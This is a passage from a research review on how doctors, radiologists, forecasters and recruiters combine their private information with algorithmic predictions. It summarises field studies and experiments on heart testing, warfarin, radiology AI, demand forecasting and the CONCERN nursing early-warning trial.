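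Widely used clinical rules recommend considering a test when the 30-day risk reaches 2%. The table compares untested patients with that threshold. Its risk groups use cutoffs from tested patients, so the top tenth contains far fewer than a tenth of untested patients.

| Untested patients | Adverse event within 30 days |
|---|---|
| All eligible patients | 1.1% |
| Top tenth of predicted risk | 15.6% |
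| Next tenth | 6.8% |
| Top quarter | 7.5% |
| Top quarter, no troponin test | 6.6% |
| Top quarter, no ECG | 4.3% |

Doctors were right to leave most patients untested, but many of the high-risk patients they didn't test were in danger. The 15.6% figure comes from a small group, probably fewer than 100 visits. However, the four highest-risk tenths together contained 6.9% of untested patients, and the rate of adverse events was above the threshold in all four.

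The last two rows address the possibility that doctors recognized the danger but thought the patients unsuitable for treatment. The researchers had already excluded people aged 80 or over and people with conditions such as dementia or advanced cancer, though a doctor may still have noticed frailty that the record didn't show. But a doctor who suspects a blockage should order an ECG and a troponin test (a blood test for heart muscle damage) even if the patient can't have surgery, because the results guide medication and monitoring. So if a patient had no ECG, the doctor probably never suspected a heart problem.

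Patients without an ECG had fewer adverse events than the whole group, so the doctors had some idea of who was at risk. But their rate was 4.3%, still more than twice the threshold. A patient's wish to avoid surgery can't easily explain the lack of an ECG, because the test is cheap and painless and would normally come before any discussion of surgery.

### Patients who arrived on different shifts

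Adverse events show that patients were in danger, but not that testing would have helped them. To find out whether testing helped, Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared patients who arrived on different shifts. The staff who first assess patients change from shift to shift, and patients assessed by some teams get more heart tests than patients assessed by others. After adjusting for the date, the day of the week and the hour, they treated the shift on which a patient arrived as close to random.

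This comparison helps account for private information because patients on different shifts should be about equally frail and look about equally ill. If doctors were already leaving the right people untested, extra tests on some shifts would bring no benefit. Across all patients, the extra tests had no detectable effect on health. But among the fifth of patients with the highest predicted risk, those who arrived on the highest-testing shifts were about 2.5 percentage points less likely to die within a year than those on the lowest-testing shifts, a reduction of about a third.

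The direction of this result is more believable than its size. In one comparison, a high-risk patient arriving on a Monday evening had a 19.9% chance of being tested on the highest-testing shifts and a 16.8% chance on the lowest. Three extra tests per 100 patients can't plausibly prevent 2.5 deaths. Another model of the same shifts gives a much wider gap, 32.3% compared with 5.8%, but even that gap would mean preventing one death for about every 11 extra tests.

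High-testing teams may also have treated heart problems better in other ways. The researchers reply that generally better care should have helped low-risk patients too, but those patients did no better with high-testing teams. That rules out the possibility that these teams were better at everything, but they could still have been especially alert to heart trouble.

Private information could still justify many individual decisions not to test. A group with a 7% rate of adverse events contains many people who didn't need a test, and the doctors may have known who some of them were. Comparing shifts provides no evidence about patients whom even the highest-testing teams would not have tested. The researchers accept this, and their simulations never assume that doctors should test everyone with a high score. Depending on the assumptions, the number of untested patients who should have been tested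 was between 16% and almost 100% of the number doctors did test.

The doctors' mistakes also followed a pattern that private information is unlikely to explain. A model with 49 variables best predicted whom doctors tested, while the best model of actual risk used 224. Doctors weighed most of the facts they used sensibly, but they overreacted to chest pain. Patients with chest pain were 16 percentage points more likely to be tested than others with the same predicted risk. The risk model also had chest pain as an input, so doctors were mostly misusing information that the model had too. More experienced doctors matched their tests to risk more closely, although the study can't show that experience was the cause.

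The researchers found similar over-testing and under-testing in insurance records for 4.4 million emergency visits by people on Medicare, the US program that mainly covers older people. This makes it less likely that the hospital was unusual. But the Medicare records don't show who had an ECG or a troponin test, so they couldn't repeat their best check on the doctors' reasons.

### Scans for blood clots in the lung

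An earlier paper, *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2016), also found that emergency doctors often tested the wrong patients. It used data on 1.9 million emergency visits by Medicare patients between 2000 and 2009 to study CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lung that is usually a blood clot. The symptoms, such as shortness of breath and chest pain, have many other causes.

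Doctors varied greatly in how readily they ordered a scan, and those who scanned the most patients found clots in the smallest share of them. A more cautious doctor will scan lower-risk patients, so this pattern alone doesn't show poor judgment about risk. The researchers also compared how well each risk factor predicted a scan with how well it predicted a positive result.

Suppose a doctor is undecided about two groups of patients and scans some of each. The scans find clots in 8% of the scanned patients who have had a clot before and in 3% of those who haven't. The doctor could find more clots with the same number of scans by scanning more of the first group and fewer of the second. As in Rambachan's test of judges, private information can't justify the gap if the doctor applies the same cutoff to everyone.

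Doctors deciding whom to scan for clots gave too little weight to recognized risk factors in patients' histories, including some used in popular risk scores. They scanned too many patients who already had a condition with similar symptoms, when a recurrence of that condition was the more likely explanation. They also scanned Black patients less often than others, even though Black patients were at higher risk. Poor targeting reduced the share of scans that found a clot by about a third.

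Correcting the weights would have mattered more than cutting the number of scans. Abaluck and colleagues estimate that 84% of doctors ordered too many scans, and that ending this would raise the net benefit of scanning by 60%. Choosing patients by their recorded risk would raise it by more than 300%, mainly by finding clots that doctors had missed.

This study's evidence on private information is weaker than the heart-attack study's. As Mullainathan and Obermeyer note, its data didn't include patients' symptoms at the visit. It also had to rely on a statistical model for patients who were never scanned, without using what later happened to them. Doctors may have had better reasons for not scanning some of these patients than the insurance records show. But it is hard to see why what doctors noticed in person would so regularly outweigh a history of clots.

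### When doctors depart from a stroke guideline

The decision to prescribe a blood thinner comes closer to a true override, because doctors had a score that came with a recommendation. Atrial fibrillation is a common irregular heartbeat that can lead to a stroke. The blood thinner warfarin prevents many of these strokes but can cause life-threatening bleeding. A points score called CHADS2 helps doctors decide who should take it. Patients get one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two for a previous stroke.

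Abaluck, Agha and colleagues (2020), in *Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines*, followed nearly 5,800 doctors who treated 113,000 newly diagnosed patients in the US health system for veterans. They searched each doctor's notes for the first mention of the score. Before that mention, doctors prescribed warfarin to about half of their patients, almost regardless of what the score would have been. Afterwards, the prescription rate fell by 4.9 percentage points for patients with low scores and rose by 1.6 points for those with high scores. Doctors who knew about the score still departed from the guideline in more than 40% of cases.

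To judge these departures, the researchers needed to know how much each patient would benefit from warfarin. Comparing treated and untreated veterans could mislead, since doctors chose whom to treat. The researchers therefore used data from eight randomized trials and a machine-learning method that estimates how a treatment's effect varies from patient to patient. They estimated that warfarin reduced the chance of a stroke by about 4 percentage points for patients near the bottom of the range and 10 points for those near the top. CHADS2 accounted for about two-thirds of the variation.

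Doctors could have acted on the remaining third of the variation, but patients who would benefit more than their score suggested were only slightly more likely to get warfarin. The researchers also added many facts from the veterans' records that the trials hadn't collected, such as past falls, dizziness, alcohol abuse and earlier bleeding, but these explained few of the departures.

The researchers then simulated what would have happened if doctors had treated the same share of patients but chosen them differently.

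| Who gets warfarin, with about half of patients treated | Preventable strokes prevented |
|---|---|
| Doctors' actual choices | 50% |
| Patients chosen at random | 50% |
| Highest CHADS2 scores first | 59% |
| Largest estimated benefit first | 62% |

By this measure, the doctors' choices were no better than random, and following even a crude score would have prevented 18% more strokes. The calculation counts only reductions in strokes that the researchers could predict from recorded facts, so it would miss any benefit from doctors' private information. It also assumes that warfarin causes about the same number of bleeds no matter which patients receive it. The trials had shown no clear differences between patients in how much warfarin increased bleeding, but they were too small to rule out such differences.

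### A second look at the same doctors

Abaluck, Agha and colleagues later reached a very different conclusion in *Are Guidelines Worth Following* (2025), a set of presentation slides, by changing their assumption about bleeding. They note that trials usually exclude the sickest patients. Without treatment, the average risk of bleeding was 5.0% among the veterans and 2.7% among trial participants. The veterans who stood to gain most from warfarin also tended to have the highest risk of bleeding, with a correlation of about 0.4.

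In an invented example, warfarin would cut one patient's chance of a stroke by 6 percentage points and another's by 4, and a bleed is as bad as a stroke. Without treatment, the first patient has an 8% chance of a bleed and the second has a 2% chance. If warfarin adds 2 points to every patient's chance of a bleed, both patients benefit, and the first benefits more. If it doubles each patient's chance of a bleed, it harms the first patient, whose risk rises by 8 points, but helps the second, whose risk rises by only 2. A doctor who treats only the second patient therefore looks wrong if the added risk is the same for everyone, but right if warfarin doubles each patient's risk.

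The researchers used the doctors' prescribing patterns to simulate a population of doctors and compared it with CHADS2 under two assumptions about the harm from warfarin. No doctor does better than the score if the harm is unrelated to the drug's benefit, but more than 90% do if the harm is proportional to the patient's existing risk of bleeding. In that second case, following the score can be worse than treating patients at random. Estimates from the trials are too imprecise to show which assumption is closer to the truth. The estimated relationship between bleeding risk and harm was positive across trials, but it is compatible with no relationship or a very strong one.

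CHADS2 contains no explicit measure of bleeding risk, so a doctor who considers that risk is using private information that the score lacks. Doctors did seem to weigh benefits against bleeding risk, so it is too early to accept the first analysis's suggestion that most of their departures were mistakes. But their use of bleeding risk is not evidence of special insight gained at the bedside, because the researchers could predict that risk from the veterans' records, and a better score could include it.

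The heart-attack study is less vulnerable to this kind of reversal because it measured deaths as well as heart problems. If extra tests had done more harm than good, that should have shown up in its results for high-risk patients.

### Radiologists with and without the patient's history

An experiment can measure the value of private information directly by giving it to some people and withholding it from others. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) did this in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, with 227 professional radiologists and 324 past patients. The radiologists always saw a chest X-ray. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI system's predictions, both or neither.

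The AI system, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and used only the image. The patient's history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, which can help interpret an ambiguous image. For example, a cloudy area on an X-ray could be fluid, pus or blood, and a persistent cough makes an infection more likely. The history was private information only because developers find it hard to obtain for training, partly for legal and privacy reasons.

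Most of the radiologists assessed 60 patients, 15 in each condition, and never saw the same patient twice. A smaller group of 33 assessed each of their 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between assessments so that they could forget the earlier ones. Another 35 assessed 50 patients each, first without the AI's predictions and then with them. Each radiologist gave the probability of several abnormalities and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad categories of abnormality in the lungs and around the heart.

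The researchers had no definitive diagnosis for most patients, so they used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists. An ideal combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's judgment would have been more accurate than 86% of them, so the radiologists' judgments contained useful information that the AI's prediction lacked.

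Seeing the history reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%, which is direct evidence that the history contained useful information and that the radiologists could use it. The gain is small, though, and may be overstated because the five experts who set the standard had also read the history. Any habit that radiologists share in interpreting a history would bring the participants closer to the experts, whether or not it brought them closer to the truth.

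Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' answers about 18% closer to those predictions but didn't reduce their average error, even though most of them would have done better by copying the AI. The predictions helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, but made the radiologists' answers worse when it was uncertain. The AI's effect was about the same whether or not the radiologists had the patient's history, so having private information did not by itself make them better at working with an algorithm.

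### How the radiologists weighted the AI

Agarwal and colleagues describe each radiologist's final judgment with the equation

log(final odds) = b × (AI's evidence) + d × log(radiologist's own odds).

The odds are the probability that an abnormality is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The AI's evidence is the logarithm of the factor by which its prediction should multiply those odds. An ideal reasoner would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (b) and their own judgment (d), and would count only what the AI adds to their own reading. In the version that best fits the data, b is 0.26 and d is 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight compared with their own judgment.

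Suppose a radiologist thinks an abnormality is 50% likely, and the AI provides new evidence that should multiply the odds by nine. An ideal reasoner would raise the probability to 90%, but with these weights the radiologist would raise it only to about 64%.

The harm seems to come from correlation neglect, the same mistake that Amin and colleagues' model is based on. The radiologists treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own, even though both came from the same X-ray. Giving the AI too little weight wouldn't explain the harm, because that would only make its predictions less useful.

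Treating an AI's estimate as separate evidence can move a radiologist's judgment in the wrong direction. For example, if 10% of patients have an abnormality, a radiologist who sees something suspicious might put the chance at 60% while the AI gives 30%. Because 30% is higher than the usual 10%, a radiologist who treats it as separate evidence will raise their own estimate, to about 67% with the estimated weights. But the AI's lower estimate already takes the same suspicious area into account, so it is probably a reason to become less confident.

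The researchers sorted the readings by how correlation neglect should affect them, then measured how the AI's predictions changed the error, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Expected effect of treating the AI as independent | Share of readings | Change in error with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, but not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Moves the right way, perhaps too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 |

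The AI's predictions helped a lot in a quarter of readings and did a little harm in the rest, so the average change, weighted by the share of readings, was almost exactly zero.

### Dividing cases instead of sharing them

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see the AI's prediction. They calculated the best way to assign cases based on the AI's prediction, assuming a radiologist's time costs $10 and varying the cost of a missed abnormality. For cloudy areas in the lungs, the AI should handle nearly every case if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss costs far more, radiologists should read about half of the cases, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction.

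The cases to assign to radiologists are mainly those in which the AI is uncertain. This fits the result for New York judges, whose clearest mistakes involved defendants with very high or very low predicted risk. Radiologists should usually read the uncertain cases without the AI, because seeing an uncertain prediction made their judgment worse in this experiment.

The recommendation depends on how these radiologists reasoned. If they had combined the evidence correctly, many more cases should have gone to a radiologist with the AI's help. The radiologists had a short training session and 50 practice examples, and might have done better with more experience. The calculation is also done for one abnormality at a time, and it assumes that radiologists would read their cases the same way if they knew the AI had already handled the easy ones.

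Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the researchers, has since argued for a similar division in practice. He and the physician Eric Topol wrote an editorial calling for clearly separate roles for AI and radiologists, according to a press release from the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025). Another option, suggested in an interview published by MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, is to train AI tools to concentrate on information that people aren't already using. Their predictions would then overlap less with the person's own judgment, so treating the two as independent would do less harm.

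### When a language model reads the same case

CheXpert dates from 2019 and only classifies images. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether their results apply to generative AI. A language model can also read the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results, so the doctor's only private information would be what nobody had written down.

Experiments that give a doctor and a language model the same written case leave out what the doctor could learn by meeting the patient. Somebody has already questioned the patient, decided which answers mattered and recorded the examination findings. Even if the model makes the better diagnosis, a doctor who had met the patient might have had something to add. To measure that, an experiment would have to let doctors see real patients, give the model only the record and check whether the doctors' judgments improved on the model's predictions.

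The radiology experiment can't show what doctors learn from seeing patients in person, because its participants worked remotely and never met any. Its 4% gain measures how much a written history helps someone reading an X-ray. A doctor at the bedside could learn much more, or a vivid symptom could mislead them, as chest pain seems to have misled the emergency doctors.

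## Why do people with useful information often fail to use it well?

Researchers who study decisions in hospitals or courtrooms rarely know exactly what a person noticed, so after a bad override they can't easily tell whether the person lacked useful information or misused it. In an experiment, they can control what information each person and the algorithm receive. The tasks are simpler than diagnosing a patient, and many participants aren't professionals, but the mistakes are much easier to identify.

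### Averaging with the algorithm

Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, asked people online to predict demand for 20 products with the help of an algorithm's predictions. They suspected that people follow a habit they call naive advice-weighting, which means using

final forecast = w × own forecast + (1 − w) × algorithm's forecast

with about the same weight w every time, whether or not they know something the algorithm doesn't. The experiment confirmed this. Participants stayed too close to the algorithm when their private information was valuable and moved too far from it when it wasn't, which raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

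Suppose an algorithm forecasts sales of 100 units for each of two products, and a store manager forecasts 140 for each. The manager knows that a local festival will add 60 sales of product A but has no private information about product B. The algorithm weighs the recorded facts correctly. From those same facts, the manager underestimates sales of A by 20 units and overestimates sales of B by 40.

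| Forecast | Product A | Product B | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Manager | 140 | 140 | 60 |
| Average of the two | 120 | 120 | 60 |
| Manager for A, algorithm for B | 140 | 100 | 20 |
| Algorithm, plus 60 for the festival | 160 | 100 | 0 |
| *Actual sales* | *160* | *100* | |

Any fixed weight from 0 to 1 gives a total error of 60 here, because any reduction in error on A adds the same amount on B. The average counts only half of the festival's effect and keeps half of the manager's misreading of facts that the algorithm had already weighted correctly. The manager would do best to start from the algorithm's forecast and change it only for the festival.

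Balakrishnan and colleagues tested two ways to help people use their private information better. In their second experiment, they showed people which facts the algorithm used, and prediction error fell by 25%, even when the algorithm's workings remained hidden. In their third, they steered people away from averaging their own prediction with the algorithm's and toward adjusting the algorithm's prediction using only their private information, and error fell by 34%.

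The second method still requires people to judge how much their private information matters. In the example, a manager who expects the festival to add more than 120 sales would do better to ignore it and follow the algorithm.

### How much of the possible gain do people get?

People can sometimes use private information well enough to achieve complementarity. In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict property prices from a table of facts. They gave people the model's estimate and a photograph of the property, which the model never received. The photograph increased both the possible gain from working together and the actual gain, and the team achieved complementarity by being more accurate than either the person or the model alone. This result is unusual. Hemmer and colleagues note that a strong model usually improves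 people's performance, but that the team does worse than the model alone in the vast majority of studies.

They define the possible gain as the error of whichever party is more accurate alone, since a perfect team would eliminate all of it. The realized gain is the part that the team does eliminate:

share realized = (error of the better party − error of the team) / error of the better party.

In an invented example, an AI gets 13 of 25 cases wrong, a person gets 15 wrong, and the two working as a team get nine wrong. The team makes four fewer mistakes than the AI, or 31% of the 13 it could have avoided. The person alone would have been right in eight of the AI's 13 mistakes, but the team gets only three of those eight right. It also solves three cases that neither could solve alone, and gets two wrong that the AI had right.

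A low share can reflect unavoidable errors rather than wasted information. In the thousand-case example, the algorithm made 300 errors, and a team that used the clue perfectly still made 220. By this formula, the team achieved only 27% of the possible gain, though nobody with the same information could have done better. Guo and colleagues' measure is more useful here because it compares people with an ideal decision-maker who has only the information available.

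### Reminding people what the model can't see

Holstein and colleagues tested whether reminders help people use their private information. They asked 664 adults in the United States to estimate the prices of 24 houses from eight facts about each house and a model's prediction. The model lacked three of those facts: the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating of the house's materials and finish. Without them, its accuracy fell from 80.6% to 69.8%. The researchers balanced the houses so that the missing facts would raise the model's prediction for half of them and lower it for the other half, so nobody could succeed just by always guessing higher than the model.

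Participants learned the true price after each of the first 12 houses, but not after the last 12, which served as the test. One group received no reminders. Another saw a single message at the start that named the three missing facts. The third saw that message and then a reminder with every house.

| Reminders | How much closer people were to the true price than the model |
|---|---|
| None | $17,466 |
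| Once, at the start | $15,560 |
| With every house | $20,226 |

All three groups beat the model, so people were using at least some of their private information. But neither kind of reminder produced a statistically significant improvement over no reminders. Among the 492 people with less experience of browsing homes for sale, the single message made predictions slightly worse, although that result is only just significant. Holstein and colleagues suggest that the message may have reduced these people's trust in the model without helping them use it better.

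Constant reminders did change how experienced participants worked. Without them, they tended to rely less on the model, and one participant who saw only the first message cited the model's missing information as a reason to ignore it. With constant reminders, their answers came closer to combining the model's prediction with the missing facts. One participant assumed the model treated each house as average on the facts it lacked, then adjusted the price up or down. This is close to the strategy Balakrishnan and colleagues encouraged.

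Information about the algorithm's inputs improved accuracy in one experiment but not in the house-price experiment, where people had only eight facts to consider and 12 chances to learn from the true price. Even people without reminders learned to use the two most informative facts the algorithm lacked, so reminders could add little. Hotline screeners have hundreds of facts to consider and rarely find out what happened to a family, so reminders might help them more.

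The house-price experiment also can't show complementarity, because everyone saw the model's predictions. Some participants might have done just as well without them.

### Counting the same fact twice

People who don't know an algorithm's inputs, like many of the Allegheny screeners, can easily count a fact twice. The 25% improvement in Balakrishnan and colleagues' second experiment suggests that not knowing the inputs hurts performance, but it doesn't show how much of the harm came from counting facts twice.

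Agarwal and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of double counting. The radiologists they studied made the mistake that Amin and colleagues model, but also gave the AI too little weight. People can therefore double-count an algorithm's evidence and still underuse the algorithm.

People may count the same information twice even if they have a list of the algorithm's inputs. In Holstein and colleagues' experiment, the model didn't receive the type of heating, which was a good predictor of price by itself. But adding it would have raised the model's accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, because its inputs already contained most of the same information. If old houses tend to have outdated heating, for example, a model that receives the year of construction will already predict a lower price for them. A person who lowers the price again because of the heating counts the same disadvantage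 twice, even though heating isn't on the list of inputs.

Holstein and colleagues found no sign that participants made this mistake, and only 4% mentioned using the heating. But ten of the 12 practice houses had the same type of heating, which probably made the heating easy to ignore. The mistake may be harder to avoid at work, because if nobody records a fact, such as how frightened a caller sounds, an agency can't use its data to check whether the algorithm's other inputs already reflect it.

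### Vivid and first-hand evidence

Private information is often vivid, and people may give vivid details too much weight. The evidence comes mainly from the field studies. For example, emergency doctors overreacted to chest pain, and some bail judges made harsher decisions after hearing about someone else's violent crime. Neither finding directly tests how people weigh vivid private information, because chest pain was shared rather than private information, and the crime was unrelated to the defendants the judges saw next.

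People may also trust evidence more simply because they gathered it themselves. Conlon and colleagues (2026), in *Not Learning from Others*, studied pairs of people who drew balls from an urn to learn about its contents. In an experiment with 292 adults, participants gave their partner's information 41% less weight than their own, even when they sat beside the partner and watched the draws. Distrust and differences in vividness are unlikely explanations, because participants saw their partner's draws for themselves.

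The partners were people, so the 41% figure may not apply to algorithms. But the radiologists made a similar mistake when they underweighted the AI's predictions. A screener who has just taken a frightening call could have both problems, because the caller's account is vivid and the screener heard it first-hand.

### Less effort with a better algorithm

Using private information takes effort, because someone has to ask the caller another question or examine the patient again. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua argues that people have less reason to make this effort when an algorithm is very good. In a simple model of hiring, a recruiter can accept the algorithm's assessment of a candidate or investigate further. A correct decision is worth 1, and the effort of investigating subtracts C from that. The recruiter investigates only if the algorithm's estimate of the chance that the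 candidate is good is between C and 1 − C.

If C is 0.1, a recruiter will investigate a candidate with an 85% chance of being good, but accept one with a 92% chance without investigating. Dell'Acqua assumes that investigating always reveals the truth, so the recruiter is always right about the candidates with an 85% chance but wrong about 8% of those with a 92% chance. A more accurate algorithm gives more of these confident predictions, so it can make the final decisions worse.

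Dell'Acqua tested the idea by hiring 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications each, based only on the applicants' mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that had tested each person's mathematics, so the right answers were known. Recruiters were randomly assigned either no tool or one of three tools of different quality, and those with a tool knew roughly how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were practice. The table shows results for the other 32, adjusted for recruiters' characteristics and leaving out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

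| Tool | Followed the tool | Correct decisions | Accuracy score including confidence (1 to 10) | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20 |
| About 75% accurate | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30 |
| About 85% accurate | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 19 |
| Perfect | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 19 |

The evidence that the weaker tool led to better decisions is thin. Its one-point lead over the 85% tool in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.5). The difference is larger on the score that includes recruiters' confidence, but the p-value is still 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the adjustments.

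The results for effort are clearer. Recruiters with the 85% tool spent about as long on each application as those with no tool, while those with the 75% tool spent ten seconds longer. This suggests that the weaker tool made recruiters more careful than usual, rather than that the stronger tool made them less careful.

In a blog post, *Human-AI collaboration*, Collins (2024) draws a different lesson from the same numbers. Recruiters with the 85% tool would have been right 85% of the time, instead of 74%, if they had never overridden it. Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy between the two groups would replicate, partly because the descriptions of the tools differed in tone as well as stated accuracy.

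The recruiters' overrides still seem to have been better than random. With the 85% tool, they overrode about 26 of every 100 recommendations. Given their final accuracy, they must have corrected about eight of the tool's 15 mistakes and reversed about 18 correct recommendations. Overriding the same number at random would have corrected only about four mistakes. These figures are rough, because the same calculation for the 75% tool implies that recruiters caught nearly all of its mistakes, which is hard to believe when they were right only 72% of the time on their own.

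The experiment provides little evidence about private information itself, because the recruiters never met the applicants and saw only part of the survey data. Reduced effort could do more harm in a job where people must look for facts the algorithm lacks.

### When the algorithm gives reasons

Telling people which inputs an algorithm uses is different from explaining why it gave a particular answer. Khanna, Wang and colleagues, in *AI Transparency Paradox*, tested explanations with 257 medical students who made 3,855 diagnostic decisions. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the AI's advice was right, but lowered it by 4.6 points when the advice was wrong, which is when a doctor most needs to override the AI. If these effects don't depend on how accurate the AI is overall, explanations raise accuracy on average whenever the AI is right more than about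 52% of the time.

This could be a particular problem with language models, which can explain a wrong answer fluently. The house-price experiments described here gave people a conventional model's estimate, and researchers still know little about whether people use private information better or worse when they can discuss a case with a language model. Byun and Wilder's prompts mostly failed to make language models' errors offset people's, and they suggest that developers may need to do this in training instead.

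## Can private information be given to the algorithm instead?

When people know something an algorithm doesn't, they often combine it badly with the algorithm's prediction. An organization could ask them only for what they know and leave the combining to the algorithm. For example, if a patient looks gray, the nurse would record that, and a model would estimate from past patients how much it should raise the predicted risk. The nurse's observation would become an ordinary input, as the type of allegation did in Allegheny County in 2018.

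The main reason to give private information to the algorithm is that a model can learn from data how much weight each piece should get, which people find difficult. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) describes an experiment in which people could adjust their forecasts using temperature data. They took account of how well temperature predicted the outcome, but imperfectly, and they didn't give the data more weight as they gained experience.

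### A fact, an adjustment or a whole forecast

A store manager who knows about a local festival could report that it is happening on Saturday, say how many units to add to the algorithm's forecast to account for everything missing from its data, or give a complete sales forecast. In each case, the store would use the report as an input to a regression, with weights based on how well past reports predicted sales.

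Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, compared asking people for a complete forecast, which they call a direct forecast, with asking for a suggested change, which they call a private information adjustment. They proved in a simple model that asking for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions, because people make random errors when they interpret facts the algorithm already uses. An adjustment leaves out most of the errors that a direct forecast includes.

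In an invented example, the algorithm already makes the best use of the recorded facts. The manager's private information is worth about 20 units of sales, up or down, and the manager estimates its effect with a typical error of 10 units. The manager also misreads the recorded facts by about 20 units, in a different direction each time. These figures are standard deviations, and the errors are unrelated to one another. The store uses the rule

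final forecast = algorithm's forecast + b × manager's adjustment.

If the manager reports only a complete forecast, the store has to calculate the adjustment by subtracting the algorithm's forecast from the manager's. The best value of b is the share of the variation in the adjustment that comes from real private information. That share is

20² / (20² + 10²) = 0.80

when the manager reports the adjustment directly, and

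20² / (20² + 10² + 20²) = 0.44

when the store calculates it from a complete forecast. If the manager says to add 50 units, the store should add 40. If the manager's complete forecast is 50 units above the algorithm's, the store should add only 22, because much of the difference probably comes from misreading the recorded facts.

The table shows the typical error of each method. The last column assumes that the manager's estimate of the effect of private information has a typical error of 40 units instead of 10.

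| Method | Good private estimates | Poor private estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Manager's complete forecast alone | 22.4 | 44.7 |
| Algorithm plus the full reported adjustment | 10.0 | 40.0 |
| Regression using the complete forecast | 14.9 | 18.3 |
| Regression using the reported adjustment | 8.9 | 17.9 |

The manager's complete forecast is less accurate than the algorithm's in both columns, but using it as an input still improves the result. Using the reported adjustment instead improves the result more, though its advantage over the complete forecast shrinks when the manager's private estimates are poor. Ibrahim and colleagues proved both patterns more generally and found support for their predictions in experiments with students and online workers.

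The advantage of asking for an adjustment disappears if people interpret the recorded facts consistently, even if wrongly. If a manager always forecasts 30 units too high, the regression can learn to subtract 30. It can't correct a manager who is too high on some days and too low on others, because those errors look just like private information.

The third row of the table is close to the method that Balakrishnan and colleagues encouraged, in which people adjust the algorithm's prediction themselves. In the last column, the third row's error is twice the algorithm's, whereas the regression learns to give the manager's adjustments little weight. But the regression needs a record of past adjustments and outcomes, either for each manager or for managers in general. A hotline that rarely finds out what happened to a family may not have that record.

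Researchers still don't know the best way to combine human judgment with model predictions. Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen (2023), in *Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain*, tested a method that repeatedly reweights the two while training the model. It was more accurate than several established methods, including using human judgment as an ordinary input. They concluded that the benefit of human judgment depends on how a company combines it with the model.

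Reporting the fact itself can be better still, because with enough past cases the algorithm can estimate the fact's effect without relying on the manager's guess. Suppose a festival always adds the same number of sales, but sales also vary unpredictably by about 30 units. After nine festivals, the algorithm's estimate of the festival effect has a typical error of 30/√9 = 10 units, the same as the manager's guess. With fewer festivals, the manager's guess is more reliable. Meehl's broken leg would be a poor input to a conventional model because there would be too few past cases to estimate its effect.

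The store must also have thought to ask about the fact. An adjustment can reflect anything the manager knows, including things the manager couldn't explain, but the manager has to know what the algorithm already uses. A complete forecast is the easiest report to collect because it requires neither the right question nor knowledge of the algorithm, but it also contains the most irrelevant error.

### Nurses' charting as a sign of worry

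Another option is to infer what people know from what they do, without asking them. Nurses often notice small changes before a patient's vital signs clearly worsen, such as paler skin, slight confusion or blood pressure that recovers more slowly after the patient is turned. A worried nurse checks the patient more often and writes more comments. According to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors*, colleagues rarely look at this documentation, even though there is evidence that a nurse's concern is reason enough to act.

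The CONCERN early-warning system turns these charting habits into a risk score. *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, the system's trial protocol, describes a combination of machine learning and language processing whose inputs include how often and when nurses assess a patient. Every hour, the system rates the patient's risk of deteriorating in the next 24 hours as green, yellow or red, and shows the rating beside the patient's name in the electronic record. Nurses and doctors on the team can click the rating to see what led to it.

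Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, tested the system in four hospitals from two health systems in the northeastern United States. They randomly assigned half of 74 units to show the rating and half to provide usual care. The trial ran for a year at each health system between October 2020 and October 2022. It covered 60,893 hospital stays and excluded patients in palliative care and those with do-not-resuscitate orders. Both groups kept their hospitals' existing rules for responding to a deteriorating patient. *Nature Medicine* published the results in April 2025, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*.

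| Outcome | Units with the rating | Usual care | Adjusted difference in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in the hospital | 181 | 265 | 36% lower |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 7.5% lower |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 25% higher |
| Hospital stays in the analysis | 33,024 | 27,869 | |

Deaths fell from 0.95% of stays to 0.55%, and the 95% confidence interval for the reduction runs from 22% to 47%. Stays were about 15 hours (8.6%) shorter on average in units with the rating. Cardiac arrests and readmissions within 30 days did not differ significantly. NEJM Journal Watch calculates that the rating prevented one death for every 250 patients, and notes that warning systems based on physical measurements have had mixed results.

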